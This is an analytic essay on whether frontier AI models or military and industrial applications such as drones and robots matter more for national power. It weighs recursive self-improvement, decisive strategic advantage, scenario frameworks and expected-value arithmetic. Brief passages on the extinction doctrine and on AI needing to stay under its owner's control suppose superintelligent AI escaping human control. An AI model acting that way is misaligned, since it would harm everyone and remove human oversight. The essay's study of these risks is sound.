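# Military and industrial AI applications compared with frontier AI capability: which matters more for national power

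## Frontier models, applications, and the question of which matters more

A country can gain power from artificial intelligence (AI) by building the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, or by putting AI to work in drones, targeting systems, robots, factories and command posts. These routes overlap, since many applications run on general models, but they require different strengths. Building the best model takes chips, capital and a fairly small number of very good researchers. Putting AI to work takes manufacturers, engineers, procurement officers and many users willing to change how they do their jobs.

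Whether frontier models or applications matter more depends on whether AI will come to improve AI so quickly that whoever is ahead at that moment stays ahead for good. Nobody can yet tell whether this will happen. Drones and robots look secondary if it does, but otherwise they may be most of what AI adds to a country's power.

### The terms

Frontier capability means what the most capable general-purpose models can do at a given time. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the American developer Anthropic, could find flaws in software and chain them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry with China, access to the model let the Firefox browser's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

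An application is a particular use of AI in a weapon, robot, factory or command system, whether or not it runs on a frontier model. Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trail the best American ones, but Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has deployed them to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or a military. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is an open-weight model, which means Alibaba publishes its parameters and anyone with the hardware can run or adapt it. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or drones. For example, the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoid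 robots on their assembly lines.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, and says none exists. Anthropic's own codebase is a partial example. By the company's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, but people still chose most of the problems.

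People often use the same name for two stronger ideas, but a laboratory could automate much of its research without achieving either. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, though some economists reserve the phrase for growth without limit in finite time.

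A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals and keep them from catching up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a hypothetical example that worries some analysts, in which an AI could locate and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the adversary unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

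### From Good's machine to the laboratories

The idea that the best model might be decisive goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and "unquestionably" an intelligence explosion would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage.

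The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably." It gives good reason to think that such a machine could contribute to its own improvement, but no reason to think that each round of improvement would come faster than the last. Better designs might get harder to find, or might have to wait for chips and experiments that cannot be sped up. The passage also discusses machines and people in general, not rival states.

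In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That paper uses a stricter definition, in which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Such an advantage could lead to what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several powers keep each other in check.

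Bostrom thinks that whether the front-runner gets that far depends heavily on how fast AI improves relative to the front-runner's lead over the next project. As a rough illustration, suppose a country leads by seven months and progress then speeds up tenfold. In the seven months before its rival reaches the same threshold, the leader makes almost six years' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival is still only seven months behind, but the gap in capability has become enormous. Without the speed-up, the leader would have made only seven months' worth of progress in that time.

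The laboratories have adopted this reasoning, and some have presented it to investors. Anthropic said in a pitch deck that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those years are nearly over and several companies are still competing, so the prediction has not come true yet, though its defenders could fairly reply that the self-improvement loop hasn't closed either. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, on the prospect of each version of Claude building the next. It also reported that OpenAI had warned six months earlier that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share what they know about it.

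These companies sell frontier models, so they benefit if people believe that frontier models determine national power. That is a reason to discount their confidence, but not to dismiss the argument, which predates all of them by decades.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

The other tradition compares AI with steam power or electricity. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they raise productivity across many industries, usually after long delays while firms reorganize to use them. On this view, a country gains mainly from using the technology widely, as factories did with electric motors, and gains little from having the most advanced version in a laboratory.

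According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because other states could keep rough parity by developing and adopting AI themselves.

Chinese policy leans this way. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology across manufacturing, health care, science and government, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most cognitive work) is not their goal. This focus comes partly from conviction and partly from necessity, since Chan also attributes it to China's shortage of computing power and capital. Smaller powers have similar motives. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states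 hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal doubts this will hold if AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly, because the followers could then never catch up.

### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published expert statements into three camps, which helps to show where the disagreement about applications comes from.

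The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its adherents expect automated AI research to remove the limit that human researchers place on progress. From then on the best AI systems set the pace, so even a small lead widens by itself. The leader turns that lead into new weapons and defences, neutralises its opponents cheaply, and stops their AI programmes by threat or by force. One work in this camp, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and others, compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (The Conquistadors also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies, so the comparison proves less about technology than it seems to.)

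The extinction doctrine largely accepts this forecast of speed and power but predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI and end up dead or permanently disempowered. If that is right, a country gains nothing by winning the race.

The replacement doctrine covers everyone who expects AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. In this view, AI makes some work, perhaps a great deal of it, faster and cheaper, but does not yield military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Amadori and colleagues call this the most varied of the three doctrines because it includes both optimists and pessimists. They acknowledge that the boundaries between doctrines are not strict and that many experts hedge.

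Applications matter most under the replacement doctrine, where military and economic strength still accumulate in the ordinary way, but they also matter under the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues list massive coordinated drone swarms and the automation of key industries among the routes from advanced AI to decisive advantage, and a country would still have to build these. The dominance doctrine's narrower claim is that the country with the best AI will be able to build them so much faster and better that what its rivals already have will hardly matter.

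Anthropic's position is more qualified than its pitch deck suggests. Its 2026 policy paper divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience. The paper ranks intelligence first but says that intelligence alone is "not sufficient", because China could overcome a deficit in models by integrating near-frontier AI faster into its economy and security services. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" on the ground that there is no finish line. Since a decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line, that objection is hard to reconcile with a strict belief in one.

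### What has to be true for the frontier to decide everything

For drones and robots to be secondary, three things have to hold together.

- The improvement loop has to sustain itself. AI must do more than speed up its own development for a while; the speed-up has to continue when human researchers and computing power stop growing.
- The lead has to last. Rivals must be unable to close the gap by research, by theft or by copying.
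- The lead has to convert into military or economic power in time, meaning before rivals catch up or act to prevent it. Conversion is the name for this step here.

Serious people doubt each of them. Anthropic itself raises a doubt about the loop, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company as Claude writes more of it. Anthropic still thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off.

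In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a single advance would give one side a lead that rivals could not close. If capability rises continuously, each level may give only a modest advantage over the one just below it, and a rival one level behind would remain dangerous. They also expect security at the major laboratories to remain too weak to rule out theft in the near future.

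Physical constraints make it harder to convert frontier AI capability into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has advanced more slowly than other AI, which makes it doubtful, at least in the short term, that a leader in AI could manufacture new weapons fast enough. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent attackers. Those who expect an AI leader to achieve dominance reply that there would be an industrial explosion, in which physical output also accelerates once AI and robots can build more robots and factories with little human labour. Anthropic thinks robotics "might quickly follow" recursive self-improvement, but says in the same paper that self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production.

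An argument that needs three things to be true at once is weaker than it seems when told as a story. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about one in three. The true figure would be higher because they aren't independent. A very fast loop would also make a lead harder to close and leave rivals less time to respond. Even a one-in-three chance of permanent dominance would be an excellent reason to care about the frontier, but not a good reason to neglect everything else.

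Frontier models still matter if the chain breaks. A country whose models find software flaws months before anyone else's has a valuable advantage, even if its lead never becomes irreversible. Whether the chain holds determines whether frontier capability overrides other sources of strength or is one of them.

### Who leads in what at the end of 2026

American developers have the best models. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to the late November Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites the research group Epoch AI, which put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. The main causes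 are tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and stronger defences against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability cheaply.

Other measurements from 2026 disagree, some of them sharply:

- Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.
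- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and saw the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index then showed a roughly constant gap.
- Britain's AI Security Institute had the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, against six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.
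- Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3% on the LiveBench test after DeepSeek's September release, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of unit. The LiveBench scores were 83.4 and 81.1, but a test on which the leaders all score above 80 does little to distinguish them. Artificial Analysis also changed its method in the autumn, which accounts for some of the 18-point difference. Months are the better unit here because the question is how long a rival needs to reach the same point. But most estimates in months use models that Chinese laboratories have published, and Anthropic says those laboratories are starting to keep their best ones private. Six to nine months seems the most reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, with no clear trend over the year.

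The American lead in computing power is much wider. Chan compares the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 with the roughly $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest over three years.

China is generally ahead in physical applications of AI. It installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to the Stanford report, and one Chinese firm, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Another, DJI, has long dominated the world market for small civilian drones. Chinese robot makers can also draw on the country's supply chain for electric vehicles, phones, batteries and sensors. But Chan rates the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in autonomous driving, and counts American firms among the best at the models that control robots. China's advantage is in making machines cheaply and in large numbers, and American firms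 may struggle to match it even where their software is better.

China also has more laboratories building good models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American frontier laboratories against a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories. Having dozens of good models is not much help if only the best model in the world matters, but it gives a carmaker or an army plenty of Chinese suppliers to choose from when it wants a cheap, adequate model to run on its own hardware.

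## How the value of drones and robots changes from one AI future to another

Cheap, adequate models and the drones and robots that run on them would be worth a great deal in some AI futures and fairly little in others. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) work out what the United States should do in eight of these futures. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They argue that confident arguments about AI policy rest on unstated assumptions about the future, and they don't forecast which future will arrive.

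### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each. They first ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself recursively, or whether progress will be "bounded and jagged". In the bounded case, systems become superb at mathematics or coding, stay weak at judgment or some physical tasks, and hit limits for at least a while. The second question is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, through theft, distillation or clever training on older chips, or whether catching up takes hardware, expertise and data that are hard to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or investing in adoption and planning to imitate later.

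| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead with no close rival |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Withstand capabilities that others will soon have |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead well and invest in robotics |
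| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long innovation race and adopt AI widely |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Entrench a comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Win on deployment and scale, as in 5G |

Robots and drones get the least attention in Worlds One and Two, where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. If China is racing, Washington might consider a second Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them, and harden data centres against theft and sabotage. If China isn't racing, the United States is alone in the lead and can slow down for safety. Sullivan and Feldman don't call for robotics in either world. Their position is close to the dominance doctrine's view of applications, although they treat a permanent lead as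 the extreme case of "hard to catch up", not the normal one.

The advice changes if superintelligence arrives but is easy to copy. When China is also racing (World Three), each side soon has whatever the other invents, so the United States has to prepare its cyber defences, biosecurity, infrastructure and armed forces for AI-enabled attacks. This requires a large programme of mostly defensive applications.

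World Four challenges the view that superintelligence makes robots secondary. In it, the United States reaches superintelligence first, others can follow quickly once they try, and China has chosen not to race. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing to turn American breakthroughs into cheap exports and to link AI to the physical world through robotics. They conclude that the United States would need to invest in robotics and advanced manufacturing itself. This seems sound, because if everyone can soon have similar software, the advantage goes to whoever can build more with it. But the same reasoning applies when China is racing and copying is just as easy, and the essay doesn't mention robotics there, which looks more like an oversight than a considered judgment.

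If AI progress is bounded, catching up is hard, and China is racing (World Five), the contest is a hard one that lasts for years. In this world, Sullivan and Feldman want a long-term industrial policy for robotics and manufacturing, and aggressive adoption of AI across industry and the military. They still want frontier models for securing American and allied systems, but think cheaper models could capture much of the market if firms integrate them well. If China isn't racing under the same conditions (World Six), the United States has time to revive lagging industries, while China concentrates on applications.

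The case for applications should be strongest in Worlds Seven and Eight, where progress is bounded and copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman say the contest in these worlds is mainly about diffusion, by which they mostly mean spreading American systems abroad through development finance, licensing and open models. They say little about factories at home. They also warn that in World Seven the United States must innovate at least as fast as China to protect its cybersecurity and its military and intelligence advantages.

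Robotics and advanced manufacturing also appear in a more general list of capacities that most versions of the future will require, along with computing power, research, talent and energy, though their relative importance varies from one future to another. Sullivan (2026) goes further in *The Tech High Ground*. Like Anthropic, he sees no finish line in the contest with China, and he argues that cheap drones, uncrewed boats and scattered sensors will be crucial to deterring a war over Taiwan. He also proposes a mobilization like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, to produce batteries and drones at home and put more robots into American factories. One of his reasons, which also applies to frontier AI, is that when manufacturing moves abroad, engineering know-how moves with it, and the country gradually gets worse at inventing things.

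The eight worlds leave out conversion. Two of the three questions roughly cover the loop and the lead, but the third is about China's intentions. If conversion requires factories, the United States needs robots even in World One, and the framework understates how useful applications are there.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on each link. All the numbers that follow are invented, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

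The chance of a decisive outcome, *s*, is the product of the probabilities of the three links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Suppose a government has one sum to spend, which would buy equal progress on the frontier or in applications. Frontier spending returns *D* in the decisive outcome and nothing otherwise, while application spending returns 1 in the ordinary outcome and nothing in the decisive one. The expected returns are *s* × *D* for the frontier and 1 − *s* for applications, so the frontier is the better investment only if *D* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*.

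| | Sceptical estimates | Confident estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The loop sustains itself | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The lead lasts, if the loop does | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The lead converts, if it lasts | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a decisive outcome (*s*) | 0.06 | about 0.25 |
| *D* must exceed | about 16 | about 3 |
| *D* must exceed, if applications help half as much in the decisive outcome | about 31 | about 6 |

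A sceptic should therefore favour the frontier only if the decisive outcome is worth more than about 16 times the ordinary one. For someone with the confident estimates, the threshold is only 3 times. Their probabilities for each link differ by a factor of two at most, but these differences multiply.

The last row drops the assumption that robots are useless in the decisive outcome. If they contribute half as much to it as frontier work does, the expected return on applications becomes (1 − *s*) + *s* × *D*/2, and both thresholds double. If they contributed as much as frontier work, no prize would be large enough to make the frontier the better investment.

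An equally good correction lowers the thresholds, because frontier models are useful in ordinary times too, for example for finding software flaws. If frontier work is worth half as much as applications in the ordinary outcome, the thresholds halve, which cancels the doubling and brings them back to 16 and 3. The thresholds therefore depend a good deal on whether a better model helps an ordinary army more than a robot factory helps a country with superintelligence, a question that rarely comes up.

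Conversion deserves more attention in this calculation than it usually gets. Take the sceptical estimates and raise one probability by 0.1. Raising the chance that a lead lasts increases *s* from 0.06 to 0.072, while raising the chance that it converts increases *s* to 0.075. Even someone who cares only about the decisive outcome might then prefer a factory that improves the odds of conversion to a security programme that protects the lead, if they cost the same. (Raising the chance of the loop itself does better than either, giving 0.08.)

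For most countries, *s* must also include a fourth factor, the chance that the country will lead. A middle power that accepts the confident estimates but gives itself a one in ten chance of leading has an *s* of about 0.025 and a threshold near 39. It can therefore prefer applications without being sceptical about superintelligence.

### Small chances of enormous stakes

The obvious reply is that *D* is far larger than 16. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian states could use it to conquer the world. If preventing such a conquest is worth a thousand times as much as the ordinary outcome, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough reason to prioritize frontier AI.

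*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, compares AGI with a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11. Defence planners prepare for plausible, consequential and demanding scenarios like these without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. That is a good argument against ignoring the decisive outcome, but it doesn't show that this outcome should come first, since planners who prepare for a terrorist attack don't spend the whole defence budget on it.

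The Taiwan example weakens the case for favoring frontier AI. Even the "ordinary" outcome could include a catastrophic war between nuclear powers, which drones might help to prevent, so frontier AI is not the only investment with enormous stakes. If losing such a war would be as bad as losing the race for superintelligence, and a given sum could lower the chance of either by one percentage point, then the choice would depend on the ordinary benefits of each investment.

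The prize may also be smaller than Aschenbrenner thinks. Sullivan considers World One the most demanding case, yet in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) he described it as not quite "winner take all" but "winner take a heck of a lot". In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz suggests that the United States might gain a stronger negotiating position without being able to dictate terms, or become sure of winning a war against all its main rivals but only with sizeable losses. Mateusz also points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed to get the political results it wanted. In partial victories like these, ordinary weapons and factories keep much of their value.

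Superintelligence could also go badly for everyone, including the country that builds it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of how two rival states choose their policies, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If we apply that figure to the example and the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, the decisive outcome keeps only 70% of its value (0.85 − 0.15), and the thresholds rise from 16 and 3 to about 22 and 4. If the catastrophe is six times as bad as the prize is good, the decisive outcome has a negative expected value, so a higher chance of reaching it lowers the value of frontier spending. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing increases the risk, partly by making safety research less likely to work in time.

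Supporters of racing can answer that staying out doesn't remove a danger if a rival builds the same system anyway. This is true when the rival would run the same risk whatever the United States does, because most of the risk of catastrophe is then the same whether or not the United States races. But if the rival is racing only because the United States is, that risk remains a reason to stay out.

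A more basic objection is that if *D* can be as large as anyone likes, no evidence against the loop could ever be strong enough to defeat the argument. The same reasoning would support any project that somebody links, however loosely, to the fate of the world. Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that speculative claims about superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems with AI. The claims are less speculative now than in 2023, but the warning still applies when the case for spending rests mainly on the size of the prize.

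If *s* is about a quarter, the case for putting the frontier first doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, because a factor of 3 is easy to believe. Evidence about the links is then more valuable than further argument about how to treat very small numbers.

### Whether multiplying the links gives too low a figure

Multiplying the chances of many uncertain steps gives a result close to zero. This can understate the chance of the decisive outcome, which could come about in more than one way.

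A leader might convert its lead into power by disabling a rival's networks, finding its nuclear forces, outgrowing it economically, or some combination of these. If each of these three routes has the sceptic's probability of 0.4 and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 0.78 (1 − 0.6³). That nearly doubles *s*, from 0.06 to 0.12, and cuts the threshold from 16 to about 7.5. Having several routes similarly raises the chance of keeping a lead, which a country might do by researching faster or by denying its rivals chips.

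However, the three routes can fail for the same reasons, so together they are worth little more than one. A rival that keeps a few nuclear missiles safe can make all three too dangerous to use, and a shortage of time hurts all three.

The chain also leaves out steps that would lower the figure: the AI has to stay under its owner's control, the government has to be able to direct the company that built it and be willing to use the advantage, and rivals have to let it happen. Mateusz thinks a plan that looks like a good bet for the United States in isolation can become a bad one after other countries react, for example by launching a similar project or attacking first.

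The estimate should be the probability that a lead lasts *given* that AI is already improving itself without outside help. A common mistake is to picture today's market, where followers catch up within months, which makes the estimate too low. Careful thought about routes and conditions might well raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.06 to 0.1, but raising it to 0.5 would take much stronger evidence about the self-improvement loop.

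### How the date changes the value of weapons usable now

Forecasts of when AI will match people vary by decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of researchers that they cite, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, while some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years. These forecasts are for a level of capability, and a self-sustaining loop might begin sooner, later or never.

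The possibility that superintelligence will make drones obsolete in two years is a weak reason not to buy them, although the money might still do more good elsewhere. Suppose a fleet would otherwise be useful for five years. If the decisive outcome comes after two, the fleet loses three-fifths of its value. Because that outcome may not happen, the expected loss is smaller: under 4% with the sceptical estimates and 15% with the confident ones.

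The risk of war before AI progress accelerates also matters. If a major war has a 3% chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one is about 6% over two years and 37% over fifteen, so a later acceleration makes weapons that work now considerably more valuable. An early one may not make them much less valuable, however, because the years just before it could be unusually dangerous. Mateusz suggests that China might strike pre-emptively if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States would then need its existing forces, even if they were expected to become obsolete soon.

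Factories are different from drones. If AI progress accelerated in two years, a robot plant that takes three years to build and fifteen to pay for itself would not be finished in time. But it could be very valuable afterwards, because the leading country would want plants already running to turn new designs into hardware.

A late date also weakens the case for frontier spending now. If the acceleration begins in 2040, today's chips will be obsolete by then and the lead in AI may have changed several times. Someone who firmly believes in the loop but expects it late could sensibly buy drones now and spend more on frontier AI later. But a country that falls behind may lose the researchers and companies it would need to catch up.

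Sullivan's planning assumption falls between these cases. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said transformative AI within a couple of years was a distinct possibility that policy has to take seriously, but that it was not inevitable by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. Governments may also be able to influence the date. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments managed that, a drone bought today would reach the end of its service life before superintelligence arrived.

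### Betting on more than one future

Experts are sharply divided on which AI future to plan for. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey with 362 responses. 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035, and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% chose a point near the middle of the scale, so a plan built around the average forecast would match few respondents' expectations. The sample is mostly North American and fairly old, and answers varied by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting only two or three actors, compared with 32% of those 65 and over.

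Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others, especially World One. They would sort policies by whether they work in several worlds, whether the government can reverse them, and how much damage they do if that first guess is wrong. Robotics does well by these criteria because it is useful in most worlds. A Manhattan Project does badly because it would waste a great deal of money if progress turned out to be bounded, and it might provoke China into the race it was meant to win. Export controls are in between, since they slow China down when catching up is hard but achieve much less when copying is easy.

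Extra spending usually brings diminishing returns, which is another reason to split the money. Suppose, in the worked example, that quadrupling the budget on either side only doubles the progress. With the sceptical estimates and a prize worth 8, half the threshold, the frontier gets nothing under the all-or-nothing rule but about a fifth of the money under the best division. Its share rises to half at a prize of 16 and about four-fifths at 32, but applications keep some funding however large the prize becomes.

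The case for hedging fails if second place is worth nothing. In World One, a country that spends half of what it needs to lead may get no benefit from it, so people who believe we are in that world are right to find hedging unattractive. Their case depends on a large difference between finishing first and second, which Kahl and Mitre doubt in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They argue that as frontier models become easier to obtain, being first may not prove decisive, and victory will go to whoever uses the technology best. They count five races with China, one to innovate and four others that include integrating AI into national security and the economy, and they consider the American position much weaker in those four than in the race to innovate. Their proposals include tax credits and grants to bring AI and robots into American manufacturing.

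*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an American economy that increasingly depends on a single bet on high-end chips, giant data centres and ever larger models. Without investment in information-processing equipment and software, American output would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. China has made the opposite bet and had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, against 394,000 in the United States. Its risk is that the industries it has chosen mature too slowly and tie up scarce capital. To hedge, the United States would therefore mainly buy robots and drones, while China would mainly buy computing power.

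Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports two analysts' argument that the United States should go further than a hedge and emphasize practical applications, as China has done, especially in robotics. That would be the right base case for someone with a very low *s*. Sullivan prefers to "lay chips on both bets". He said on PBS that he couldn't judge whether language models will make advances in robotics possible or whether robotics needs "world models", which map the physical world instead of predicting the next word. He would therefore fund both, and the capacity to build robots and autonomous systems quickly and in large numbers.

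A government that hedges also needs a rule for when to change its hedge. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying reassessment to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to raise the estimate for the loop and move money towards the frontier. Neither would be much evidence about conversion, so the government would also have to watch how quickly its factories and armed forces could turn a new design into something they can use.

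## Can AI research done by AI speed itself up?

One of the events that Sarma and colleagues would watch for is the automation of more than half of AI research, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that progress is speeding up. Progress could slow down even at a laboratory that replaced its whole research staff with AI, because the remaining ideas might get harder to find more quickly than the AI gets better at finding them.

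### The loop and the condition it has to meet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what it would take for AI research done by AI to speed itself up. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

In their model, AI does part of the research alongside people. The research raises algorithmic efficiency, so training an AI model to a given level takes less computing power. (Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) The same chips can then produce a more capable AI model, which is used in the next round of research. Efficiency also affects research directly. Old discoveries can make new ones easier, but usually people find the easy things first and the rest take more work.

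The strength of each step is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more efficiency gives 0.5% more capability, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is 0.5. Write *a* for the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, *b* for the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and *c* for the elasticity of new improvements to capability. Progress then accelerates without outside help if

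*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The dividing line is 1 because a laboratory whose efficiency is 1% higher needs 1% more new improvements to keep growing at the same percentage rate. The two cases below use invented numbers and hold researchers and chips constant.

| | Below 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: improvements from 1% more efficiency | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| *b*: capability from 1% more efficiency | 0.5% | 0.5% |
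| *c*: improvements from 1% more capability | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| *a* + *b* × *c* | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| First doubling of efficiency takes | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling takes | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling takes | 42 months | 3.4 months |

AI could do a lot of useful research and progress could still fade, or progress could accelerate, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

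In most industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more researchers. Whether AI is different depends on *b* × *c*, the part that works through capability.

A sum above 1 may also fall back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If code uses a chip at half its theoretical maximum, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Similarly, if AI can improve only the steps that account for half the cost of a training run, the run will still cost at least half as much as before. This is Amdahl's law again. A few months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence of an acceleration lasting years.

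### The threshold of 15% and the estimate of 9%

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product has to exceed 1.

The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be roughly threefold a year, so the return is 1. The second is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and get a value of about 6.5 from how the index has historically risen with training compute. At that value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would do the same.

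The third factor is how much research effort rises when models improve by one point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper has almost no direct evidence for this factor, so it solves for it. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each one-point gain in capability must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

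The comparison figure of 9% is a rough estimate from past models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its coding agent, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). At that rate, the loop would have about 0.6 of the strength it needs.

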